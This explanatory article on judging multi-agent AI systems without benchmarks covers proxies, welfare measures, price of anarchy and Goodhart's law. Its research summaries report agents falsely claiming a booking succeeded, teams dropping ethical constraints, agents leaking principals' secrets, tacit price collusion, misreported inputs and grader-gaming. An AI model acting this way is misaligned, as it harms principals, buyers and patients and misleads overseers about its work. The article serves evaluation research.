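# Judging whether a system of many autonomous agents succeeds when no benchmark exists

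## What does it mean to judge a group of agents without a benchmark?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI programs that act in the same environment and affect one another, whether they cooperate on a task or compete, trade and bargain. Companies and laboratories use these groups to write software, search for information, analyse data and prove theorems. Evaluating a group means finding out whether it achieves what its users want, and at what cost. To evaluate single AI models, people have often used a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Much of the work now given to groups of agents has no benchmark, so evaluators have to rely on other evidence. The evidence they can get depends on why there is no benchmark.

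### Agents, systems and runs

An agent is a program that chooses its own actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent observes the effects of its actions and adapts. The agents in this textbook consist of a large language model and a "harness", the code that writes the model's prompts, passes its commands to tools such as a web browser, and returns the results.

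*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents as S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents, E is the environment they share, such as a folder of code or a set of websites, C is the pattern of who can send messages to whom, and Ω is the rule for coordinating their work. Changing any one of the four gives a different system. The same three agents might work separately and pool their answers at the end, talk freely among themselves, or send everything through a coordinator, and these arrangements may not perform equally well.

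Suppose a town council uses a *report team* of three agents to write reports on open questions. The planner splits each question into parts. The researcher looks for sources and drafts the text, and the checker compares the draft with the sources and sends faulty passages back. Their environment is the web and a shared folder. The planner exchanges messages with the researcher, and the researcher with the checker. The coordinating rule is that no report goes out until the checker approves it. The council is the principal, meaning the person or organisation the agents act for.

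A run is one complete execution of the system, from the council's question to the finished report. Its trace is the full record of messages, actions and tool results. The trace may not match the final result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an agent whose last message reads "Your flight has been booked" when the booking database holds no reservation. An outcome measure assesses the final result, which in this example is the state of the database. A process measure assesses how the agents reached that result. For the report team, the share of true claims in the finished text is an outcome measure, and the share of cited sources that the checker opened is a process measure. Evaluators also use proxy measures, quantities that are easy to record and stand in for the success they care about. One example is the number of citations,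 which can rise without the report getting any better.

Groups can also show emergent behaviour, which nobody can infer from studying the members individually. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as both a benefit and a risk. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mundane example from simulated consulting firms staffed with AI agents. When some agents refused to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. A test of one agent could not have revealed this, because the behaviour depends on how agents respond to a colleague's refusal.

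### What a benchmark supplies

A benchmark needs ground truth, a correct answer or true state to check results against. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much labour that takes. It contains 652 programming tasks built from 12 open-source code libraries. Each task assigns two agents different features to add to the same code, and neither agent can see the other's assignment. A program then merges their work and runs the tests for both features on the merged code. Eight of the researchers created the features, tests and reference solutions, and the team confirmed that each task's two features can coexist, so a pair's failure can't be blamed on an impossible assignment.

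Even a benchmark score can mislead. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better solution for the customer, but failed under the benchmark's rules. In that case the score lacked validity, which is the degree to which a measure captures what its users say it measures. This problem is a greater concern when evaluators have to make up their own measures.

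### Three situations without a benchmark

People say "there is no benchmark" in at least three different situations.

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a town council asks how heavy traffic would be today if the town had never built its bypass. Nobody can measure that traffic, now or later. Evaluators are in much the same position with a scientific problem until it is solved. *Development of Evaluation Techniques for Multi-Agent Systems*, an activity of the engineering standards body IEEE, concerns problems in medicine, climate science and engineering that have no public solution. Its organisers expect agents to produce interesting hypotheses, along with factual inaccuracies and logical errors.

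An evaluator can still check the bypass report, although the available checks are much better at exposing a bad report than at confirming a good one. The evaluator can check whether the cited sources contain the traffic counts attributed to them, whether the arithmetic is correct, and whether any passages contradict each other. The evaluator can also give the team a similar question with a known answer, such as the traffic in a comparable town that never built a bypass. Repeating the run and comparing the reports helps a little, but agreement among five runs is weak evidence because agents built on the same model may repeat the same mistake.

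In other cases the answer can be known, but only late or at high cost. The council might ask how many passengers a planned tram line will carry in its third year, a figure that won't be known until after the council has spent the money. Or it might ask whether the old pipes contaminate the drinking water, which months of laboratory sampling would settle. Ground truth is scarce in these cases, so the evaluator has to decide how best to use it. One option is to pay for a full check of a few reports picked at random. Another is to ask the team old questions whose answers are now known, while blocking everything published after the date of each question, though the underlying model may have seen the answers in training. The evaluator can also record the team's forecasts and score them once the true figures are known. Early signs, such as ticket sales in the first month, are available sooner,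 but someone has to show that they track the third-year figure.

The third difficulty is disagreement about what a good result is. The report team's choice of the best plan for the market square could satisfy the shopkeepers, who want parking, and annoy the residents, who want quiet. No later discovery will settle that disagreement. Anthropic's guide notes that experts may disagree on whether a piece of research is comprehensive, and that a market survey and a scientific report call for different standards. The evaluator can collect evidence about preferences, such as which report each group of readers favours and how often two readers with the same instructions agree. It also helps to keep the scores for different qualities separate. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) reports eight dimensions separately and, where a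 decision needs a single total, requires evaluators to declare the weights before scoring. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes the result can change the weights afterwards. Even when readers disagree about the whole report, its factual claims, such as the price of paving stones, can still be checked in the ordinary way.

A single report often mixes all of these. A report on the tram would contain a passenger forecast, a claim about what would have happened to the buses without the tram, and a recommendation. Giving the whole report one score ignores the evidence that exists for its parts, so it makes sense to separate them before choosing any measure.

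### A result that a computer can check

Some tasks have no benchmark but can still be checked decisively. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 autonomous agents had resolved a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that a fluid that starts smoothly, under a smooth outside force, can develop a "singularity", a point where its speed grows without bound in finite time. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, they worked for about 88 hours. OpenAI then checked the proof with Lean, software that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

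The Navier-Stokes problem had no known answer to compare the agents' work with. OpenAI did not know whether the fluid always stays smooth, and it set separate groups of agents to prove and to disprove that it does. The argument was extremely hard to find, but checking it in Lean was mechanical. Anyone can repeat the check, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, so nobody has to trust the company about the mathematics.

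The check settles whether the theorem is proved, but not whether 10,000 agents were a good way to find the proof. To learn that, an evaluator would need to know what one agent, or a hundred, would have done with the same model and the same amount of computing. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) does not allow that comparison, because its groups differed not only in size but also in their prompts and the versions of the problem they worked on. Nearly 100 agents did solve a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. That does not show that 100 agents would have sufficed for Navier–Stokes, because OpenAI had listed the Euler question among its "easier" problems and gave the Euler solution to the agents that went on to Navier–Stokes.

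The cost also depends on which attempts are counted. Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. Company representatives told reporters that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. The agents used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems OpenAI tried in the same effort. The smaller token count is the right one for estimating the cost of this proof alone, but anyone deciding whether to assign large groups of agents to famous problems should use the larger one, because that decision also means paying for attempts that fail.

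The system that succeeded also included people. During the effort, OpenAI's staff moved agents over from other problems, used the company's coding tool Codex to pass the most useful insights between groups, and switched the agents to a newer version of the model. The agents alone therefore can't automatically be credited with the proof. Lean also has no bearing on the dispute over where the approach came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on closely related problems and had put drafts into Codex, has asked whether that material helped. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw his work, but it cannot rule out that de-identified usage data helped improve its models.

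### Why testing each agent is not enough

Testing each agent separately may be easier than judging the whole group, but it doesn't show whether one agent will catch the mistakes another makes, so a team whose members all pass can still fail. In the report team, suppose the researcher gets 10 claims in every 100 wrong, and the checker finds 90% of the mistakes that a tester plants in sample drafts. If the researcher's own mistakes resemble the planted ones, about one false claim in 100 remains (10 × 0.1 = 1). If they are all of a kind that the checker overlooks, which is quite possible when both agents run on the same model, all 10 remain. The agents' separate test scores are identical in both cases.

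Misunderstandings between agents are just as invisible. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had 32 models solve small mazes, first alone and then with a copy of themselves. In pairs, each agent saw only part of the maze, and both had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse in pairs, including many that solved the mazes well alone. In one conversation, an agent gave positions as (row, column) and its partner read them as (column, row), both sensible conventions. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same under either reading, so the agents had no sign of the mix-up at first.

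Software teams fail in similar ways. Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only about 25% of the tasks in CooperBench, about half the rate of a single agent doing both parts of the work. Khatua and colleagues found that the agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises and held false beliefs about what their partners were doing. *NP-Bench*, the test suite in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), helps to separate lack of skill from lack of information. In one test, agents had to adapt to a shared contract, which is an agreement about how pieces of code fit together. Without a signal about the contract, every model scored 0.00 because the necessary fact was nowhere in its context, so a better model would not have helped. Given the same plan, the frontier models scored 1.00 and a small model 0.60, which shows that better models made better use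 of the information when they had it.

Whether a group does better than a single agent depends partly on the task. Kim and colleagues held prompts, tools and computing budgets equal and found that groups ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent, on financial reasoning that divides easily into parts, to 70.0% worse, on planning in which each step depends on the last. The rules agents follow also matter. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents binding procedures for shared work and retested them on 47 CooperBench tasks. The pairs completed 28 tasks and a solo agent completed 26, whereas the benchmark's ordinary pairs had done worse than the solo agent. The two-task margin is too small to show that the pairs were better than one agent, but they no longer did worse.

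In a second experiment by Du and colleagues, an evaluator who looked only at individual code changes would have picked the wrong system. Over 360 runs of longer software projects, the single agent had the highest rate of accepted code changes, 86% compared with 81% for the team with binding procedures. But the single agent completed only 8.2% of the sets of requirements in the final product, while the team completed 19.8%, using roughly twice as many tokens.

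Good results with two agents also do not guarantee good results with a larger team. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a set of planning tasks for embodied agents, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. The strongest models stayed fairly stable, so the decline may matter less as models improve.

A model that behaves well alone may not behave well in a team either. Shen and colleagues compared teams with a single agent running the same model on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethical constraints. The teams met the business goals better but followed the developer's rules of behaviour less closely. Transcripts suggested that this happened because agents working on a narrow piece of the problem lost sight of constraints on the whole. The researchers designed the tasks to create this conflict, so the result does not measure how often ordinary teams misbehave, but it does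 show that testing a model alone is not enough to establish how a team will behave. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accordingly recommends testing all the agents together in a controlled environment, over many rounds of interaction and in the configuration planned for real use.

Most existing benchmarks offer little help in judging a group of agents. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, Meiklejohn (2026) lists nine benchmarks that appear in multi-agent research and counts seven as designed for single agents. Their scores leave out duplicated work, communication overhead and what happens when one agent gets stuck. A group can therefore have a benchmark score that doesn't measure how well its agents work together.

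Someone evaluating the report team, or 10,000 software mathematicians, has to ask what would count as success, for whom, and what evidence could reveal a failure in time to act on it. They also have to ask whether a simpler system would have done as well for the same money, whether the agents' collaboration contributed anything, and whether the result would be the same in another run or outside the test.

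## Whose success should be measured?

All three agents in the report team work for the town council, so the team succeeds if the council gets a sound report at a reasonable price. Nobody needs to ask how well each agent did for itself. Success is harder to judge when the agents have different principals. Suppose four stallholders each send an agent to bargain over pitches on the market square. One deal would raise every stallholder's income by €10 a day. Another would bring the first stallholder €40, the next two €3 and €1, and the last one nothing. The better deal for the group depends on how an evaluator combines the four figures, which requires judging whose gains count and how much.

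### Combining individual results

| Measure | Even deal (10, 10, 10, 10) | Uneven deal (40, 3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 40 | 44 |
| Minimum | 10 | 0 |
| Nash product | 10,000 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | about 0.69 |

The uneven deal ranks higher only by sum, a measure that treats a euro as equally valuable whoever receives it. Using the sum is easiest to defend when the stallholder who gains most can pay those who lose out. The first stallholder could give the others €29 of the €40, leaving all four with €11 each, which every one of them would prefer to the even deal. Without such payments, the larger total does not help the stallholder who got nothing.

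An evaluator who uses the minimum considers only whoever does worst. By that standard (10, 100, 100, 100) is no better than the even deal, which many people would find hard to accept. The Nash product, which multiplies the gains together, is a compromise. Raising someone's gain from 1 to 2 doubles the product, and so does raising it from 40 to 80, so an extra euro counts for more when it goes to someone who has gained little. The evaluator has to measure each gain from what that principal would have had without a deal, and if any principal gains nothing, the product is zero.

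The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the gains are. For n gains x₁ to xₙ, it is the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j, divided by 2n times the total. In the uneven deal, the six pairs of stallholders differ by 37, 39, 40, 2, 3 and 1, which add up to 122. The formula counts each pair twice, so the coefficient is 244 / (2 × 4 × 44), or about 0.69. Using the coefficient alone would ignore the size of the gains, since (1, 1, 1, 1) also gets 0, the score for perfect equality.

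Pareto efficiency requires the weakest value judgement. A deal is Pareto efficient if no other feasible deal would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The criterion rules out (9, 9, 9, 9) when the even deal is available, but it can't rank the even deal against the uneven one, because the first stallholder and the other three prefer different deals.

Adding payoffs also requires comparable units, and agents' payoffs are often scores that a designer made up. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) points out that rescaling one player's payoffs leaves equilibrium behaviour unchanged but may change which outcome has the highest sum. If the evaluator records the first stallholder's gains in units of €4, the sums become 32.5 for the even deal and 14 for the uneven one, which reverses their ranking. The Nash product falls to 2,500 for the even deal and stays at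 0 for the uneven one, so the even deal still ranks higher. The paper identifies the Nash product as the standard choice when payoffs are not comparable.

Two measures can give very different verdicts on the same market. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a simulation in which shopping agents competed for ten headphone models, with one unit of each. When four of the shoppers had unusual tastes, the market reached 99.1% of the highest possible total utility but only about 0.27% of the best possible Nash welfare, which is based on the product of the agents' utilities. One agent did worse than it would have under random assignment. Judged by total utility alone, this market would look nearly perfect. But one agent with utility near zero can make the product very small however well the others do, so the 0.27% doesn't by itself mean that the market failed almost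 completely.

### The price of anarchy

A group can do badly without any member making a mistake. The economist Arthur Pigou gave an example in 1920. Two roads lead from a suburb to a station. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow one takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it, so it takes 30 minutes if half do and an hour if all do. Since the narrow road is never slower, every driver takes it, and everyone's trip takes an hour. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

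Someone who could assign drivers to roads could shorten the average journey. It takes x·x + (1 − x)·1 = x² − x + 1 hours, which reaches its minimum of 3/4 of an hour at x = 1/2. In this example, the price of anarchy is the average journey time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible average, or 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3.

Under the better plan, half the drivers still need an hour and the other half need 30 minutes. Nobody loses, so the original equilibrium was not Pareto efficient. But every driver needed an hour in that equilibrium, so an evaluator who looked only at the Gini coefficient would prefer it to the better plan.

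Calculating the ratio requires knowing the optimum, which nobody does for most real tasks, but theory sometimes provides a limit. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) notes that the ratio for road networks can't exceed 4/3 if travel times rise linearly with traffic, though it can be far higher if they rise more steeply. It also cites an estimate from Singapore of 1.11 to 1.22 for an upper bound on the price of anarchy, so the actual ratio there is probably lower. In single-item auctions where the winner pays its own bid, every equilibrium achieves at least 63.2% of the best possible welfare, according to *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026). The paper calls this guarantee pessimistic and argues that markets of AI agents often do better. Such a guarantee assumes that the agents have reached an equilibrium, which an evaluator would have to check.

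Rough bounds can still be useful. Suppose the stallholders' agents reach a deal worth €44 in total and a human mediator then finds one worth €55. If no arrangement could bring the square more than €66, the best possible total is between 1.25 and 1.5 times what the agents achieved. Human groups can provide a similar reference point. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), language-model agents tended to exhaust a shared supply of apples that human players sustained, which shows that better play was possible even if nobody knows the best.

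In a simulation, the evaluator knows the rules and can often compute a good outcome from them. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which four copies of a model shared a renewable energy reserve. Each copy was told to keep its own electricity running, and the copies couldn't communicate. When demand stayed within the reserve's fastest rate of renewal, the GPT, Gemini and Grok models preserved the reserve. When demand exceeded that rate by 20%, the average reserve fell below the level at which it renews fastest within five to seven rounds, and the same agents later had worse service.

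The researchers computed what a planner serving the whole group would have done, and what four selfish users would have done. Both would have sustained the reserve if they gave later service substantial weight (a discount factor of 0.95). The problem therefore differed from Pigou's, because these models ran down a reserve that patient selfish agents would have sustained, and did so to their own detriment. Having both comparisons helps an evaluator separate losses caused by conflicting interests, which changing the incentives may fix, from losses caused by short-sighted choices, which would require more patient agents.

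Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, measured success against two reference outcomes. They had six models play four social dilemmas, games in which rational players end up not cooperating although all would gain if everyone did. They rescaled the payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The average was 0.07 in the plain games, 0.23 when players could see detailed records of their partners' past behaviour, 0.59 when they played repeatedly with the same partners, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts promising payments to each other. Payoffs under contracts were split unevenly between models. GPT-4o averaged 0.45, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14. A model can score above 1 because contracts move points between players.

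### Keeping several scores

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) argued that no single number can adequately track a group with mixed incentives. Their four measures became a model for later work. Their agents learned by trial and error to collect apples, which regrew faster when more apples were nearby and stopped regrowing once an area was bare. An agent could also remove another from the game for 25 steps by hitting it with a beam.

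Efficiency is the total reward collected per time step, and equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. In a game of 1,000 steps, harvesting steadily throughout scores about 500, while stripping the orchard at a steady rate over the first 200 steps scores about 100. Peace is the average number of agents not in time-out.

For roughly the first 900 training games, the agents were clumsy, apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to its eventual peak. Then the agents became so quick that they stripped the orchard. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about game 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered, eventually passing their original levels. On those two measures, the group seems to have learned restraint. But peace, another measure, fell during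 this recovery because the agents were using a beam to knock each other out of the game, which left fewer of them to harvest. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one agent in twelve, that agent took over a territory and collected more than the rest.

Studies of language-model agents have kept this approach. Many use GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which agents talk and then decide how much to take from a shared resource, such as a fishery. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses GovSim's five measures: how many months the resource lasts, the share of runs in which it lasts all 12, the average gain per agent, equality (with the same formula as in Perolat and colleagues), and the share of actions that take more than is sustainable. The paper combines them into one score, with weights of 2/8 each for the two survival measures and overuse,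 and 1/8 each for gain and equality. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) combines the same five into a "system health" score with equal weights.

The weights can change which group ranks higher. Suppose one group scores 1 on both survival measures and on avoiding overuse, but 0.4 on gain and equality, while another scores 0.6 on the first three and 1 on the other two. They tie at 0.76 with equal weights, but the first group leads by 0.85 to 0.70 with the unequal weights. Both formulas also count survival twice, since a run that lasts all 12 months raises both survival measures.

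The definition of "efficiency" needs checking, because a group can earn the highest possible total payoff and still score as inefficient. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which studies groups whose leaders have more power than other members, agents earn that maximum, $1,440, by taking nothing from the pool for 12 rounds. But efficiency reaches 1 only if they take exactly the sustainable amount. The study also reports how much the leader takes, which a total would not show.

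Market studies have to decide whose gains to count. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which agents represent both restaurants and customers. Its main measure is consumer welfare, the value of each customer's satisfied need minus the price paid, summed over all purchases. The researchers generated the customers and restaurants, so they know the optimum. They also compare the agents with simple rules that use limited information, such as buying from the cheapest restaurant that has the right dishes, without checking for outdoor seating. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents came very close to the optimum when they received the three best matches for each request.

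That measure omits the restaurants' income. If a customer's agent negotiates $2 off a meal, consumer welfare rises by $2 and the restaurant loses $2, so the score improves although the market as a whole has gained nothing. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* adds the seller's revenue to the buyers' gains, so such transfers cancel out. Reporting the two sides separately is more informative than either measure. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) did this for services whose sellers know better than buyers what the buyer needs. Consumers almost always did much better than sellers when the agents were language models, whereas sellers often earned more in an earlier experiment with people.

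### Scoring each agent against its own principal

When agents negotiate or share a project, a principal can also lose something that isn't counted in any payoff, such as a secret. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the software company Salesforce, examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents with different principals had to work together. Each agent ran in its own sealed environment, with documents and credentials the others couldn't see, and could reach the others only by message. The 488 scenarios belong to eight families. Four cooperative families, including legal work and customer records, account for 374 of them. Another 56, in software engineering and security, mix shared and conflicting interests, and 58, in commerce and contract negotiation, set principals against one another.

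The researchers scored three layers separately. The environment layer covers what happened, such as which tools the agents used and which records they changed. The result layer covers whether the finished contract, report or database entry is correct. The conduct layer covers how the agents treated their principals and one another in their messages. Each layer can be used to check the others. For instance, if an agent writes that it fetched a document, the environment log shows whether it did.

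In one scenario, a vendor and a client settled a dispute over poor service for $24,000. Both filed matching records, and the deal passed all ten checks on the result. But the vendor's agent had revealed the confidential findings of an internal review to justify refusing one of the credits. The AI judge of conduct gave the agent 4 out of 10 for disclosure. Higher scores appear to mean worse conduct, since a seller's agent that revealed its principal's secret minimum price of $350,000 in a lease deal got a 9. That deal also had a perfect result score.

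The researchers used the traces to derive *A²-Failures*, a list of 20 ways in which such agents fail, whereas the closest earlier taxonomy covered teams with a shared workspace and goal. Five of the failures concern finding and using other agents, five concern mistaken or inconsistent records, four concern checking claims, and six concern conduct, including leaks, collusion and acting on expired approvals. Whether agents contacted one another depended mainly on how the task was worded. The researchers found no case in which an agent went back to a source, unprompted, to check another agent's factual claim. One lead agent wrote that an expert report had "not been provided" without asking anyone for it, though another agent had it, and the lead's work still scored 0.75.

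A total can also obscure gains that the parties missed. Of 175 valid contract agreements, 73 were not Pareto efficient. The parties filed matching contracts, but another deal could have made at least one of them better off without making the other worse off. These counts describe the scenarios the researchers built, nearly half of which were legal scenarios. AI tools did much of the tagging, and people checked the consequential cases. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore make claims about which failures occur, not how often they would occur elsewhere.

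The researchers conclude that evaluators must score each agent separately, against its own principal's instructions and the rules of the setting. This argument is strong when interests conflict. A negotiator serves its principal well by keeping a price limit secret, but an agent that has to report a security breach fails if it keeps evidence secret. Evaluators couldn't tell these cases apart from a group total. But the researchers also define a conduct failure by the principal and the rules, "not by the other party's interest". Under that definition, all the agents could pass while their success harms people who have no agent.

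### People whom no agent represents

Price-setting is the clearest case. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model sellers instructed to value future profits converged on prices about 22% above the competitive equilibrium. Each served its principal well, but buyers paid more. Shekkizhar and colleagues count collusion as a failure when it breaks the rules, but these sellers needed no explicit agreement, so they may not have broken any. The markup was 36% with three such sellers and 3% with five. Scoring each seller separately would miss the harm to buyers, because it depends on the make-up of the market.

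The experiments by Shen and colleagues also involved third parties. In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Teams found the cheapest policies, and those policies missed the most cases. The hospital's agents would look successful if they were judged only on cost. Across the consultancy tasks, refusals by single agents explained only about 22% of their ethical advantage over teams, so most of the gap came from what the teams proposed.

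An evaluator could still try to score agents individually by adding a duty to outsiders to every agent's instructions. This would catch an agent that recommends leaving sick patients untreated, but it would help less with a shortage or price rise that results from many individually acceptable choices, as on Pigou's roads. How often the fault lies in the group rather than its members remains uncertain. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses several experiments, including the one by Shen and colleagues, to argue that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, but concedes that none of them showed that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand.

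Measuring harm to outsiders is difficult partly because the evaluator may not know what those outsiders want. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) instead measures a bystander's influence, using the mutual information between the bystander's actions and the state of the world some steps later. For a bystander equally likely to choose either of two moves, this is 1 bit if the moves lead to different states and 0 if they lead to the same state. The paper subtracts the bystander's influence under a trained assistant from its influence under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. A positive difference means that the trained assistant has reduced the bystander's influence.

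In small grid worlds where an assistant moved boxes to help one user, bystanders lost influence in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions. These figures don't measure how common the problem is in offices or markets, because the bystanders were simulated and did not adapt to the assistant, and losing influence is not always a harm. Even with the layout fixed, the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, so comparing objectives could reveal a way to help the user while reducing others' influence less.

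The agents might agree on a deal that pleases all four stallholders but blocks the path wheelchair users take across the square. An evaluator would notice this only if they thought of wheelchair users and compared access before and after the deal. It makes sense to list the people affected before the agents start bargaining, when nobody yet knows whose omission would make the result look better.

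## When can a simple measure stand in for success?

After the council decides whose interests its reports should serve, someone still has to judge how good each report is. A specialist might need two days to check every claim in a report, but counting its citations takes a second. A proxy such as the citation count is worth using if it leads to roughly the same decisions as the full check. That depends largely on what happens once people, or the agents themselves, start trying to raise the count.

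### Proxies in common use

| Proxy | What people take it to indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Messages exchanged | Collaboration | Agents repeat themselves or clear up misunderstandings |
| Tokens used | Effort or, if low, efficiency | Agents redo each other's work, or skip checks |
| Tasks closed | Progress | Agents close tasks early or split them into smaller ones |
| Cost per task | Efficiency | The cheapest system leaves work for people to repair |
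| Agreement among agents | Correctness | Agents make the same mistake |

Ratings from contests between agents are also proxies, since they record wins rather than useful work.

Message and token counts are hard to interpret because a high count can be a good or a bad sign. Cost is easier to interpret because the council cares about it for its own sake, but it has to be read alongside a measure of quality. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports both. The model GPT-6.2 Sol scores about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra on an index of benchmark results, at about 15% of the cost per task. That is a strong reason to choose Sol if the index reflects the buyer's kind of work. Cost also changes when prices do. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra, so a team could become cheaper without working any differently. It therefore makes sense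 to record tokens and prices separately.

A simpler flaw in counting closed tasks is that somebody has to decide when a task is finished. Du and colleagues found that the system with the highest rate of accepted code changes does not necessarily complete the most requirements. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, uses a stricter count. It includes a project only if human evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent at the time, Fable 5, reached 15.8%. If any submission counted, an agent could score 100% by handing in something for every project.

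Still, simple measures have advantages. Software can record them for every run with almost no effort, so an evaluator can compare 100 designs instead of three and notice within minutes that a change has doubled the token count. Two people counting the messages in a trace will get the same number, whereas two specialists may disagree about a report. A fixed count also makes it harder to argue for a favourite design after the results are in. Simple measures are especially useful as alarms. If one report costs 20 times as much as usual, something has probably gone wrong, and an evaluator can act on that without believing that cheap reports are good.

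### How selection weakens a measure

A simple measure can stop tracking success once it guides choices. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and all four could affect the report team.

*Regressional* Goodhart affects every inexact measure because it comes from error in the proxy. A design with a very high score is probably good, but luck has probably raised its score too, so its quality tends to be less impressive than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player.

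*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selecting for a measure leads to cases unlike those in which people saw it correlate with success. Among teams that exchange 20 to 60 messages per report, those that exchange more may write better reports, but a team that exchanges 5,000 is probably stuck in a loop.

In *causal* Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Careful reports may have many citations because careful researchers read more, but ordering a team to add ten citations won't make it read more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same possibility for the length of a model's answers. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, selecting for length may produce long answers that are no better.

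*Adversarial* Goodhart requires agents with aims of their own. Suppose the council favours teams whose reports pass the checker at the first attempt. A checker pursuing this target can meet it by approving everything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set adversarial Goodhart aside because the models it studied were too weak for such strategies, but it warned that later models might not be. By November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that GPT-6.2 Astra seemed "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly" (*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). This is his opinion, not a measurement, but it suggests that evaluators should no longer assume their agents are too weak to game a score.

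### Picking the best of 100 designs

A calculation shows how much quality can be lost by selecting on a proxy. Suppose the council compares 100 versions of the report team, each with different prompts and rules. The true quality of a version, G, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its proxy score is M = G + E, where the error E is independent of G and has the same distribution. The council picks the version with the highest M.

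The variances of independent quantities add, so M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected proxy score is 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of M, so on average half of any score is quality, and the winner's expected true quality is about 1.77. More generally, a design with score m has an expected quality of m × σ²(G) / (σ²(G) + σ²(E)), where σ² is variance.

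Taking the score at face value would overestimate the winner's quality by a factor of two, but using the proxy to choose was still a good idea. A random choice would have an expected quality of 0 and a choice based on perfect measurement 2.51, so choosing with this very noisy proxy achieved 71% of the possible gain. Comparing more designs improves the result further, and with 1,000 of them the winner's expected quality rises to about 2.29.

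Gaming can wipe out this gain. Suppose one of the 100 designs pads its reports, which adds 10 points to its proxy score but is unrelated to quality. This design almost certainly wins, because the best of the others scores only about 3.5. Its expected quality is 0, so the council gains nothing over a random pick. If the padding also makes the reports harder to read and lowers their quality by 1, the council does worse than a random pick.

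Errors can have the same effect even when nobody is gaming the measure. A normal distribution almost never produces values more than five standard deviations from the mean, but a *heavy-tailed* one occasionally does. A citation counter that sometimes records one source a thousand times has heavy-tailed errors. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, comparing more designs makes the council more likely to pick a winner whose top score is an enormous error, and the winner's expected quality eventually falls back towards 0.

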